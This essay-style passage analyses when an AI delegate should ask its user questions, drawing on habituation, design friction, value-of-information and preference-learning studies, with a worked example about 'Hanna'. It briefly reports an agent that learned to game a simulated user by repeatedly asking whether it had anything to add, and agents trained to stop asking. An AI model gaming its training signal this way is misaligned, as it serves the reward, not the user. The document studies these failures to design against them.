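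Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same was true for students whose warnings kept changing. So the changing look probably held their attention, at least for three weeks.

*SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, predicts that varied warnings will eventually lose their effect too. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) lists a 2019 replication that failed to reproduce the data from an earlier habituation experiment. The replication added a payment for participants and used a different statistical test, so it doesn't disprove habituation, but the size of the effect may depend on how much people have at stake.

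A similar trend appears in real work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The proposals didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same months. But all the main agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved, and a sensible reviewer would approve better code with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best, though they had no measure of code quality that could rule out this other explanation.

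In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust.

An invented example shows how this affects what a delegate learns. Suppose the delegate is 60% sure that Hanna wants oat milk, and asks whether to keep buying it. If she reads every question and answers correctly 90% of the time, a yes raises its confidence to 93%, as with the neutral question about seats. If, after months of questions, she reads only one in five and presses yes to the rest, a yes raises its confidence to just 64%. A no still means an 86% chance that she doesn't want the milk, because she says no only when she has read the question. But the delegate now gets a no 8% of the time instead of 42%, so it will miss most of its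 mistakes.

### Slowing people down in a chatbot

A designer might try to keep people attentive by making the easy response harder. Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of doing this in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. Their 24 participants each wrote eight short texts on set topics, one without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of the six frictions. After each text, they rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot, and the table shows how much each friction added.

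| Friction | Added ownership | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Requests need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the request | +1.92 | The most frustrating; some padded their requests |
| The person drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | +1.04 | The least frustrating; some liked giving their view first |
| The person holds down four keys to see the reply | +1.00 | It occupied both hands and made scrolling difficult |
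| The reply disappears after 15 seconds | +1.21 | Almost as frustrating as the word minimum |
| Each reply is one sentence long | +1.38 | People split the task into smaller questions |
| The chatbot replies only with questions | +2.25 | Useful for forming a view, annoying for finding facts |

All six frictions increased people's workload and the time they took. Writing a text with the ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average. The word minimum added 3.41 minutes, and the chatbot that only asked questions added 2.96. On average, every friction made the task slower than writing without AI. Writing without AI also gave people the strongest sense of ownership. A delegate can fail in the same way if Hanna spends longer answering its questions about dinner than she would spend choosing dinner herself.

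People mostly resented effort that didn't help their writing. One participant said that entering 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off". Another met the word minimum by typing strings of single letters, and a third pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. When replies kept disappearing, some people focused on saving the text instead of developing their ideas. Several wanted to turn frictions on and off, for example to get probing questions while they worked out an argument and direct answers when they needed examples.

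The sessions lasted about an hour, so the study can't show which frictions people would tolerate for months. Deciding what to write is also harder than deciding what to eat. But the workarounds suggest that if the delegate made Hanna type a reason for each choice, she might soon be typing "fine". A forced wait can work when it gives people time to read something useful. In one experiment described in *SoK*, people had to wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email, and they fell for fewer phishing attempts. But a delay before Hanna can approve seat 14C would give her nothing new to consider.

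### Asking fewer questions and grouping them

Limiting how many questions an agent asks can save the user a lot of attention with little loss in performance. Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models as agents on customer-service and shopping tasks, with another model playing a user who revealed preferences only when asked. With no limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. An agent that also checked each question against the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13%, with little further loss in score. These savings are estimates because the user was simulated, but checking whether Hanna has already answered a question is plainly worthwhile.

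Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people answer them more carefully. In Yan's simulation, one group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting the rules took up much of the time saved. The group approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Part of this gap may exist because people who had chosen "never" no longer got those prompts. But the group with rules also let through more out-of-task actions overall, about 4.2 of the seven per person, compared with 2.8 in the other group.

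People had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who grow more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about the actions that mattered. For Hanna's delegate, that means dropping the question about bin bags and keeping the one about her friend's present.

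When a delegate does need to ask a question, the answer can cover more than one case. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a permission system that offers a few scopes for an approval, such as one file or everything in its folder, instead of a choice between "once" and "always". Hanna could say that oat milk is fine for this order, for this month or until she changes her mind. The Notion user's request for a 30-minute permission follows the same idea.

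Grouping questions reduces interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask the user to approve a plan once instead of each step. Hanna's delegate could collect the week's questions and ask them when she plans her groceries on Sunday, so that ten questions interrupt her once instead of up to ten times.

But a group of questions is harder to read than a single one, and Zhang and colleagues score bundled requests as more effort. A single "approve all" button would have the same flaw as approving the whole Lisbon booking at once, so each item needs its own answer. The list should be short, because attention seems to fall during long runs of prompts and recover after a break. Five questions every Sunday would probably get better answers than 65 once a quarter, though nobody has tested this with a delegate.

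### Undo instead of confirmation

For low-stakes actions, the delegate could go ahead and let Hanna reverse the result. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the person can cancel, and a chance to undo the action afterwards. The delegate could place the grocery order at six, send one message listing anything new, and leave the order open for changes until eight. Hanna would spend no time on an order she was happy with.

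This works only if she can undo the action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools by how reversible their effects are. The tools' own labels differed from the draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools that the researchers could compare. In tests with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether the system had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. When the system used the ratings to decide when to ask for approval, it stopped the relevant action in all 29 recorded runs where the researchers could link an attack to a particular action. A rule that distinguished only between reading and writing stopped it in 18. The ratings added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

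*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should judge undo by its consequences, since cancelling a command doesn't remove data that someone has copied. If the delegate sends a dinner invitation to the wrong person, deleting the event from Hanna's calendar doesn't change what that person knows. Actions that are harder to repair should get stronger checks beforehand. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would help Hanna decide how carefully to read.

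Undo is much less useful for learning what she likes, because leaving the button unused doesn't show that she liked the result. It can replace an approval prompt for a cheap purchase, but not a question about her preferences.

### Questions that people can't answer by reflex

When the delegate needs a real answer, the question should be hard to answer without reading it. One way is to vary how the question looks, and the three-week experiment by Vance and colleagues is good evidence that this slows habituation. But their warnings protected people from danger, and making a question about milk wobble on the screen would probably annoy Hanna more than it helped her.

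Changing the order of the answers is less intrusive. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 laboratory study in which people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random order. An active choice with its options in random order, like the one among three flights, has the same advantage, because no option is a "yes" and Hanna has to look for the one she wants. This takes less effort than the frictions that made people commit to an answer before seeing advice, and the effort goes into choosing.

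Random order also lets the delegate check whether she is still reading. When there are two options, the one she prefers will be at the top about half the time. If she is reading, she has only a 1 in 256 chance of picking the top option eight times in a row, so if that happens, she has probably stopped reading. The delegate should then give those answers little weight and stop asking her questions for a while.

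## Deciding when a question is worth asking

If Hanna will read only a limited number of questions carefully, the delegate has to choose which ones to ask. Under decision theory, it should ask when the expected loss that the answer would avoid is greater than the burden of asking. The delegate can apply this rule well only if it can estimate fairly accurately how often its own judgments are wrong.

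### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose the delegate picks the wrong option 10% of the time, Hanna's own answers are wrong 5% of the time, and each question counts as a loss of 1 unit for her. If a mistake counts as a loss of L units, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.10 × L, and asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × L + 1. Asking is therefore better when 0.05 × L is more than 1, that is, when L is more than 20.

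Losses can be measured in questions instead of money. A mistake has a loss of 20 if Hanna would answer 20 questions to avoid it. She might do that to avoid booking a non-refundable hotel in the wrong part of Lisbon, but not to avoid buying the wrong crackers.

Hossain and colleagues, who built the CAPTURE memory system, prove a general version of this rule. If every mistake is a loss of 1 and every question a loss of κ, asking beats acting when e > κ + ε, where e is the agent's error rate without asking and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. Their proof assumes that answers are equally likely to be wrong in either direction, which isn't true of a leading question.

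The threshold is much higher if Hanna approves by reflex. If she catches only 13.6% of the delegate's errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and never rejects a correct choice, a prompt avoids an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.136 × L. The prompt is then worth showing only if L, the loss from a mistake, exceeds about 74.

The threshold for asking falls when one answer settles many choices. For a single choice with a loss of 10, asking saves only 0.5 on average, too little to justify the question. If the same answer settles ten such choices, it saves 5 and the question is worth asking. This is a good reason to ask about a preference instead of a purchase. If the delegate asks Hanna whether she wants oat milk at all, rather than whether to buy one carton, her answer settles the next ten orders.

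### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Sometimes the delegate also has to decide whether Hanna wants anything done. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a Microsoft program called LookOut that read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or prepared a calendar entry. Each option has one value if the person wants the help and another if they don't, and the best option has the highest average value, weighted by that probability.

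Suppose a friend emails Hanna to suggest dinner on Thursday, and her delegate could book a table. The values below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| The delegate's response | Hanna wants a table | Hanna doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Books | 1 | 0 |

With these values, the delegate should do nothing if the probability that she wants a table is below 29%, book if it is above 89%, and ask in between. If she is in a meeting, an interruption is more disruptive, so the values for asking might drop to 0.8 and 0.6. The delegate should then ask only when the probability is between 50% and 75%.

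At 80%, the delegate would normally ask Hanna, but the narrower range means it books the table without asking when she is busy. If the booking can wait, the delegate should ask after the meeting instead. Horvitz also recommended delaying help until people were ready for it, and found that people reading longer messages wanted LookOut to wait longer before stepping in.

LookOut users could change the values or set the two thresholds themselves. Hanna could do the same by category, with a wide range for travel and a narrow one for groceries.

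### The value of information

The value of information is how much a delegate can expect its decision to improve from learning an answer. It equals the sum of p(y) × V(b_y) over all possible answers y, minus V(b). Here b is the delegate's current beliefs, b_y is its beliefs after answer y, p(y) is the probability of that answer, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given beliefs b.

Suppose the delegate is booking Hanna's seat, there is a 60% chance that she prefers the aisle, and a wrong choice carries a loss of 5. Booking the aisle without asking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5, or 2. If the delegate asks first and her answer is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.25. The value of information is therefore 1.75, so if asking carries a loss of 1, the question is worth asking. For a carton of milk, with the same uncertainty but a loss of 2 for a wrong choice, the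 value is only 0.7, so the question isn't worth asking. A delegate that asked whenever its confidence was below 80% would ask both questions.

In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apply this calculation by estimating what a user might answer and how each answer would change their beliefs. In one task, the agent saw which flights a person had chosen in five earlier rounds and could ask questions before predicting their choice among three new flights. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of settings, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task and to the penalty for each question.

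The method did badly when the penalty for each question was very high. In a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, it led by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't, on average, do worse than one that asks nothing, since it can always choose not to ask. The method's estimates were probably inaccurate, and the models' stated probabilities were indeed less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

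Dong and colleagues also give every question the same penalty, which they describe as a simplification. The tenth question Hanna has to answer in a day probably burdens her more than the first.

An agent needs to ask fewer questions if people can easily correct it afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in REVOIR, a method that asks a question only if the net value of asking exceeds the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested.

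They also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR even did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

Relying on corrections is risky for Hanna because she may complain about only one unwanted seat in 20, whereas the simulated user in the main tests corrected every answer that missed the point. Suppose a wrong hotel costs her 30 if she says nothing and 2 if she corrects it. If she always corrects the delegate, a mistake costs 2 and asking isn't worthwhile. If she corrects it only one time in 20, the average mistake costs 28.6, which is above the threshold of 20 for asking.

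### Asking about what would change the decision

When a delegate is uncertain about a fact, it should ask only if the answer could change what it does. If Hanna is cooking for friends on Saturday, her delegate has reason to ask whether any guest has a nut allergy, since that may change the menu, but it doesn't need to ask who dislikes olives if none of the dishes it is considering contains them.

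*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which missing facts would change the best plan. Its 43 planning tasks include routing drivers, scheduling and staffing. In each task, some facts are missing from the records, and the agent can learn them only by asking a simulated operator. The researchers modelled the operator's replies on 79 sessions with real people. An optimisation program calculates how much each missing fact matters. Many of the facts that change the best plan have a "twin", a fact of the same form about something else that does not change it. For example, one vehicle's early return time may rule out the obvious route, while another vehicle's makes no difference.

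The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four tested, asked an average of 8.2 questions per task, yet 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions, and 98% of its first plans failed. Both did far better when they received all the facts at the start, so most of the difficulty was in finding out what they needed to know. These tasks are harder than planning a dinner, but the results suggest that letting a delegate ask more questions doesn't ensure that it asks the right ones. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions and still found only 37% of the relevant facts.

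A fact can also seem useless until the agent knows something else. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides didn't affect the best plan based on the records alone, but it did once the other missing facts were known. REVOIR would tend to undervalue a question about that limit because it looks only one question ahead. A delegate would make the same mistake if it didn't ask whether Hanna's mother can manage stairs, since every hotel on its list had a lift, and then switched to a list of cheaper hotels, half of which don't.

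### How long to wait before asking again

The same reasoning can set the interval between re-confirmations. Suppose Hanna has just confirmed a preference. Let q be the question cost, T the number of months until the delegate asks again, r the number of times a month it uses the preference, L the loss from each wrong use, and λ the chance each month that the preference changes.

Questions cost q/T per month. A change comes, on average, halfway between two questions, so the delegate acts on the old preference for about T/2 months and causes a loss of rLT/2. With changes arriving at a rate of λ per month, the total monthly cost is about

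q/T + λrLT/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives T = √(2q/(λrL)).

Suppose the delegate orders milk four times a month, and each question counts as a loss of 1 and each wrong carton as a loss of 5. If λ is 0.02, so that about one such preference in five changes within a year, the best interval between questions is 2.2 months.

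| Months between questions | Monthly cost of questions | Monthly loss from outdated preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 2.40 | 2.48 |

If preferences change a tenth as often (λ = 0.002), the best interval is 7.1 months, only about three times as long, because the formula takes a square root. For an airline seat preference that changes equally rarely, has the same loss and comes up once every two months, the formula gives 20 months.

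These inputs are invented, and a designer would know the real values only roughly, but moderate errors don't raise the total cost much. If the delegate asks twice as often as it should, or half as often, the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. An estimate of λ that is off by a factor of four has the same effect.

The formula assumes that the preference was right when the interval began, so it doesn't apply to an unconfirmed guess. If there is a 40% chance that Hanna never wanted the oat milk, each month of waiting has an expected loss of 8 in this example, and the delegate should ask straight away. The formula also leaves out evidence the delegate can get without asking. If Hanna adds oat milk to the basket herself, the delegate can restart the interval.

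### What the calculation leaves out

The value of information measures only how much an answer would improve the outcome, so it leaves out Hanna's wish to choose her oldest friend's present herself.

A designer could add a bonus for such decisions, so the delegate asks when the loss avoided plus the bonus outweighs the burden of the question. But it's hard to see how anyone would measure the bonus, and a company that earns commission on presents would have a reason to set it low. It seems better to skip the calculation for anything Hanna has said she always wants to choose. Dong and colleagues write that people should be free to decline questions or proceed without them. That protects Hanna from unwanted questions, but it doesn't help when she wants to choose and the delegate never asks.

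The calculation also fails when the delegate is overconfident. After Hanna's Lisbon flights, it estimated a 93% chance that she prefers the aisle, when the evidence supported only 60%. At a 7% chance of error, it would ask about her seat only if the loss from a mistake exceeded about 47. At the correct 40% chance of error, it would ask if the loss exceeded about 3. The loss from a wrong seat is 5 in this example, so the delegate should ask but doesn't.

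Not asking then makes the delegate more confident in its mistake. After six more flights without a complaint, it would estimate its chance of error at 5%, the same as for her answers. Asking would then seem worthless however large the possible loss, because the delegate would trust its own guess as much as her reply. Better reasoning may not help if it starts from the same belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications when set to think harder, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving their answers.

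### Questions chosen at random

To catch confident mistakes, the delegate should ask some questions at random, whatever its confidence. Random questioning has a long history in experience sampling, a research method that prompts people to report their intentions, needs or feelings. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) compared random prompts with increasingly sophisticated ways of choosing when to ask. A selective method can make sense when each question has to yield as much information as possible. But if it selects questions using the model's own uncertainty, it will miss entries that the model is confidently wrong about, which random questions can catch.

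The delegate words each audit question neutrally and compares Hanna's answer with the option it would have chosen. Suppose it audits 20 two-option preferences from a group it rates as 95% certain, and 5% of her answers are wrong. About two answers should differ from its choices if that rating is accurate, and about eight if its choices are wrong 40% of the time. A designer could treat six or more disagreements as an alarm. The alarm would go off in fewer than 1% of such audits if the rating were accurate, and in about 89% if the error rate were 40%.

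When the alarm goes off, the delegate should lower its confidence in the whole group, which makes ordinary questions about those preferences worthwhile again.

Random questions are better at exposing a type of mistake than a particular one. If Hanna's profile has 100 entries and the delegate audits two different ones each month, the seat entry has only about a one-in-four chance of being checked within a year. Twenty audits would take ten months. A company could get results much faster by pooling audit outcomes from many users. The pooled results might show, for instance, that preferences inferred from booking emails are often wrong. The company would need to collect only the type of evidence behind each entry and whether the user's answer matched the entry, not the preference itself.

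The lottery can also give more weight to entries that the delegate uses often and the person has never confirmed, as long as the weights don't depend on confidence. It can't replace exploration, because it covers only what is already in the profile.

### Learning how often someone wants to be asked

People differ in how much they want an assistant to ask, and the same person may want more questions about family than about work. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these interaction preferences and tests whether agents can learn them. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users based on television characters, renamed so that models can't recognise them. Each user has 14 interaction preferences, such as how much the agent should do alone and how it should ask for missing information, with separate settings for work and personal life.

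Each user and agent went through 99 sessions covering four months. The users showed their preferences only through their reactions. Five times, an action by the agent turned out badly and the user changed a preference, as a person might start requiring confirmation after an assistant sent a message too soon.

The researchers tested four models with four memory systems. Picking settings at random would be right 45.2% of the time.

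| Memory | Right setting | Right for both work and personal life | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Notes file read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Three systems that search stored memories | 49.9% to 50.0% | 19.9% to 22.2% | 10.8% to 15.0% |

The last two columns are stricter because the agent has to be right twice. The middle column covers only preferences that differ between work and personal life. An agent that always picked the same setting would score zero in both columns, so some of the low scores reflect fixed habits. Even so, the best memory system scored 25.4%, so it failed to follow about three changes in four.

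In a sample of decisions, the search-based systems gave the model a relevant interaction preference in only 7 of 334 cases, while the notes file did so in 60 of 111. In two cases the researchers examined closely, the search-based systems had stored the user's objection but didn't retrieve it. Hanna's instructions about questions should therefore be in a short list that the delegate always reads, not in a large memory that it searches.

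The list also needs to record where each instruction applies. Agents using the notes file often applied a preference from one part of life to the other. If Hanna says "stop asking me about every little thing" while ordering groceries, the delegate could also stop asking about her work trips.

When the researchers told the models which setting was right, the models selected it almost every time but didn't always follow it. Two of the settings they followed least well required them to gather information from the user, either step by step or in a structured way. The models mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.

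*PrefIx* (2026), an earlier benchmark by the same team (Li, Chen and colleagues), gave agents an easier task. It defined 31 settings for 14 interaction preferences, including how often an agent asks for confirmation. Four models received a sample of past interactions that hinted at the simulated user's preference. Ratings of the user's experience rose by an average of 7.6%, and ratings of how well the agent matched the preference rose by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5.

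The tested models also served as judges, although their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with those of five volunteers on a small sample. The two benchmarks suggest that models can adapt when given the evidence directly, but have much more trouble finding it in months of history. Neither benchmark tested real users, so a delegate should probably ask Hanna how often she wants questions instead of inferring it from her reactions.

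### How a delegate can learn never to ask

A delegate that learns from reactions may conclude that it should never ask questions. If Hanna snaps at three questions during a bad week, the delegate might raise its estimate of the question cost from 1 to 8. With the error rates used earlier, the threshold for asking rises from a loss of 20 to 160. The delegate then asks about almost nothing, so it never finds out that her mood has improved.

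Training can build this in before Hanna meets the delegate. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares a model trained with patient simulated users to one trained with impatient ones. When the researchers fixed the number of questions, both models improved by almost the same amount with a patient user (50.6 and 48.7 points), so both had learned to ask useful questions. When the models could choose how many questions to ask, the one trained with patient users got 1.86 fewer answers than under the fixed number. The one trained with impatient users got 4.78 fewer, even though it was now tested with a patient user.

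Penalising questions can also look more successful than it is if a designer looks only at the share of questions that are good. In an experiment in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), an agent trained without penalties asked an average of 4.65 questions, of which 51% were good. With penalties for questions that took users more effort, it asked 0.81, of which 90% were good, but the average number of good questions fell from 2.39 to 0.72. A small bonus for good questions raised that number only to 1.02. Some of the lost questions may have been unnecessary.

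An overly helpful simulated user causes the opposite problem. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), one agent learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user would then reveal the next piece of information. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. Real people may also be less forthcoming. In Tang and colleagues' sessions with people, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

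Interrupting users less often is sometimes right. In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a home assistant on ratings from 32 simulated users over 14 days. It went from about 24 suggestions an hour, the most it could make, to about six, and its average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 out of 4. But the gains were smaller for users who were open to new experiences, and Kim and colleagues suspect that training mainly reinforced suggestions that users already rated well. A delegate trained on user satisfaction could similarly stop asking the questions it is most likely to learn from.

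To avoid this, the delegate should take "not now" to mean that the timing is bad, not that the question is unwelcome. It could separately estimate how much a question burdens Hanna in the mornings, during work hours and on Sundays, and let each estimate drift back towards normal as it ages. It should also keep asking a few random questions, whatever it learns from her reactions. Hanna could turn these off, but only by saying so, so that her reactions during a bad week don't end them.

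### A month with ten questions

Suppose Hanna allows the delegate ten questions in June. This limit changes the rule slightly, because questions now compete for the ten places. If the least valuable of the ten chosen saves 1.7, a question that saves 1.5 has to wait, even though it saves more than the 1 lost by asking it.

Two of the ten questions are random audits. The next ones cover flights and her oldest friend's present, which she has said she always wants to choose. The delegate then ranks the rest by how much loss an answer would avoid, assuming that 5% of her answers are wrong.

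| Decision in June | The delegate's reasoning | Technique | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin bags | 5% chance of error, so asking saves nothing | Plain action | 0 |
| "Prefers mild food" | The ten-day limit has passed | Expiry | 0 |
| Weekly oat milk | 40% chance of error on four cartons, with a loss of 2 each; asking saves 2.8 | Re-confirmation | 1 |
| Monthly meal kit | 20% chance that she no longer wants it, with a loss of 10 a month; asking saves 9 over six months | Re-confirmation | 1 |
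| Two unfamiliar dinners | It needs to know how each one went | Exploration | 2 |
| Flight to Lisbon | She always chooses flights | Active choice | 1 |
| Seat on that flight | The old entry has lapsed; asking saves 1.75 on this flight and 10.5 over six | Expiry, then re-confirmation | 1 |
| Hotel in Lisbon | 10% chance of error, but free cancellation lowers the loss to 5; asking saves 0.25 | Plain action | 0 |
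| Friend's birthday present | She always chooses this | Active choice | 1 |
| Random audits | A lottery picks two entries | Re-confirmation | 2 |

That makes nine questions, with one left in reserve. On the first Sunday, while Hanna plans her groceries, the delegate asks about the oat milk, the meal kit and the first audited entry. She keeps the oat milk and cancels the meal kit, which she had stopped cooking in April.

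On Tuesday she needs the flight. The delegate shows her three flights in random order. She picks one, and the delegate shows her seats 14A and 14C on it. She takes 14A. The delegate shows her the two emails behind its old guess only after she has chosen the seat, and she replies that a colleague made those bookings.

The delegate had already reserved a refundable hotel near the station, based on a preference it inferred from the same emails. Its estimate of a 10% chance of error now looks far too low, so it uses the spare question to ask where she likes to stay. She wants somewhere quiet, so it changes the reservation before the cancellation deadline.

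On Sundays, the delegate plans most of June's dinners to match her usual mix. In the second week, it adds a Georgian dinner, marked "new to you", and asks the following Sunday whether to order one again. It does the same with another unfamiliar dinner in the third week. It also asks whether she has a present in mind before showing her any ideas. The second audit is on the last Sunday.

Late in the month, the supermarket stops selling her usual coffee. Asking about a replacement would save 1.4, but the delegate has used up its budget for questions. It picks a similar coffee, records that it made the choice itself, and postpones the question until July. If the decision had been about a non-refundable £400 hotel room, the delegate should have exceeded the budget and asked, because a limit meant to save her attention shouldn't lead to such an expensive mistake.

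In June, Hanna answers ten questions on about six occasions, which costs her five or six minutes of careful reading plus the interruptions.
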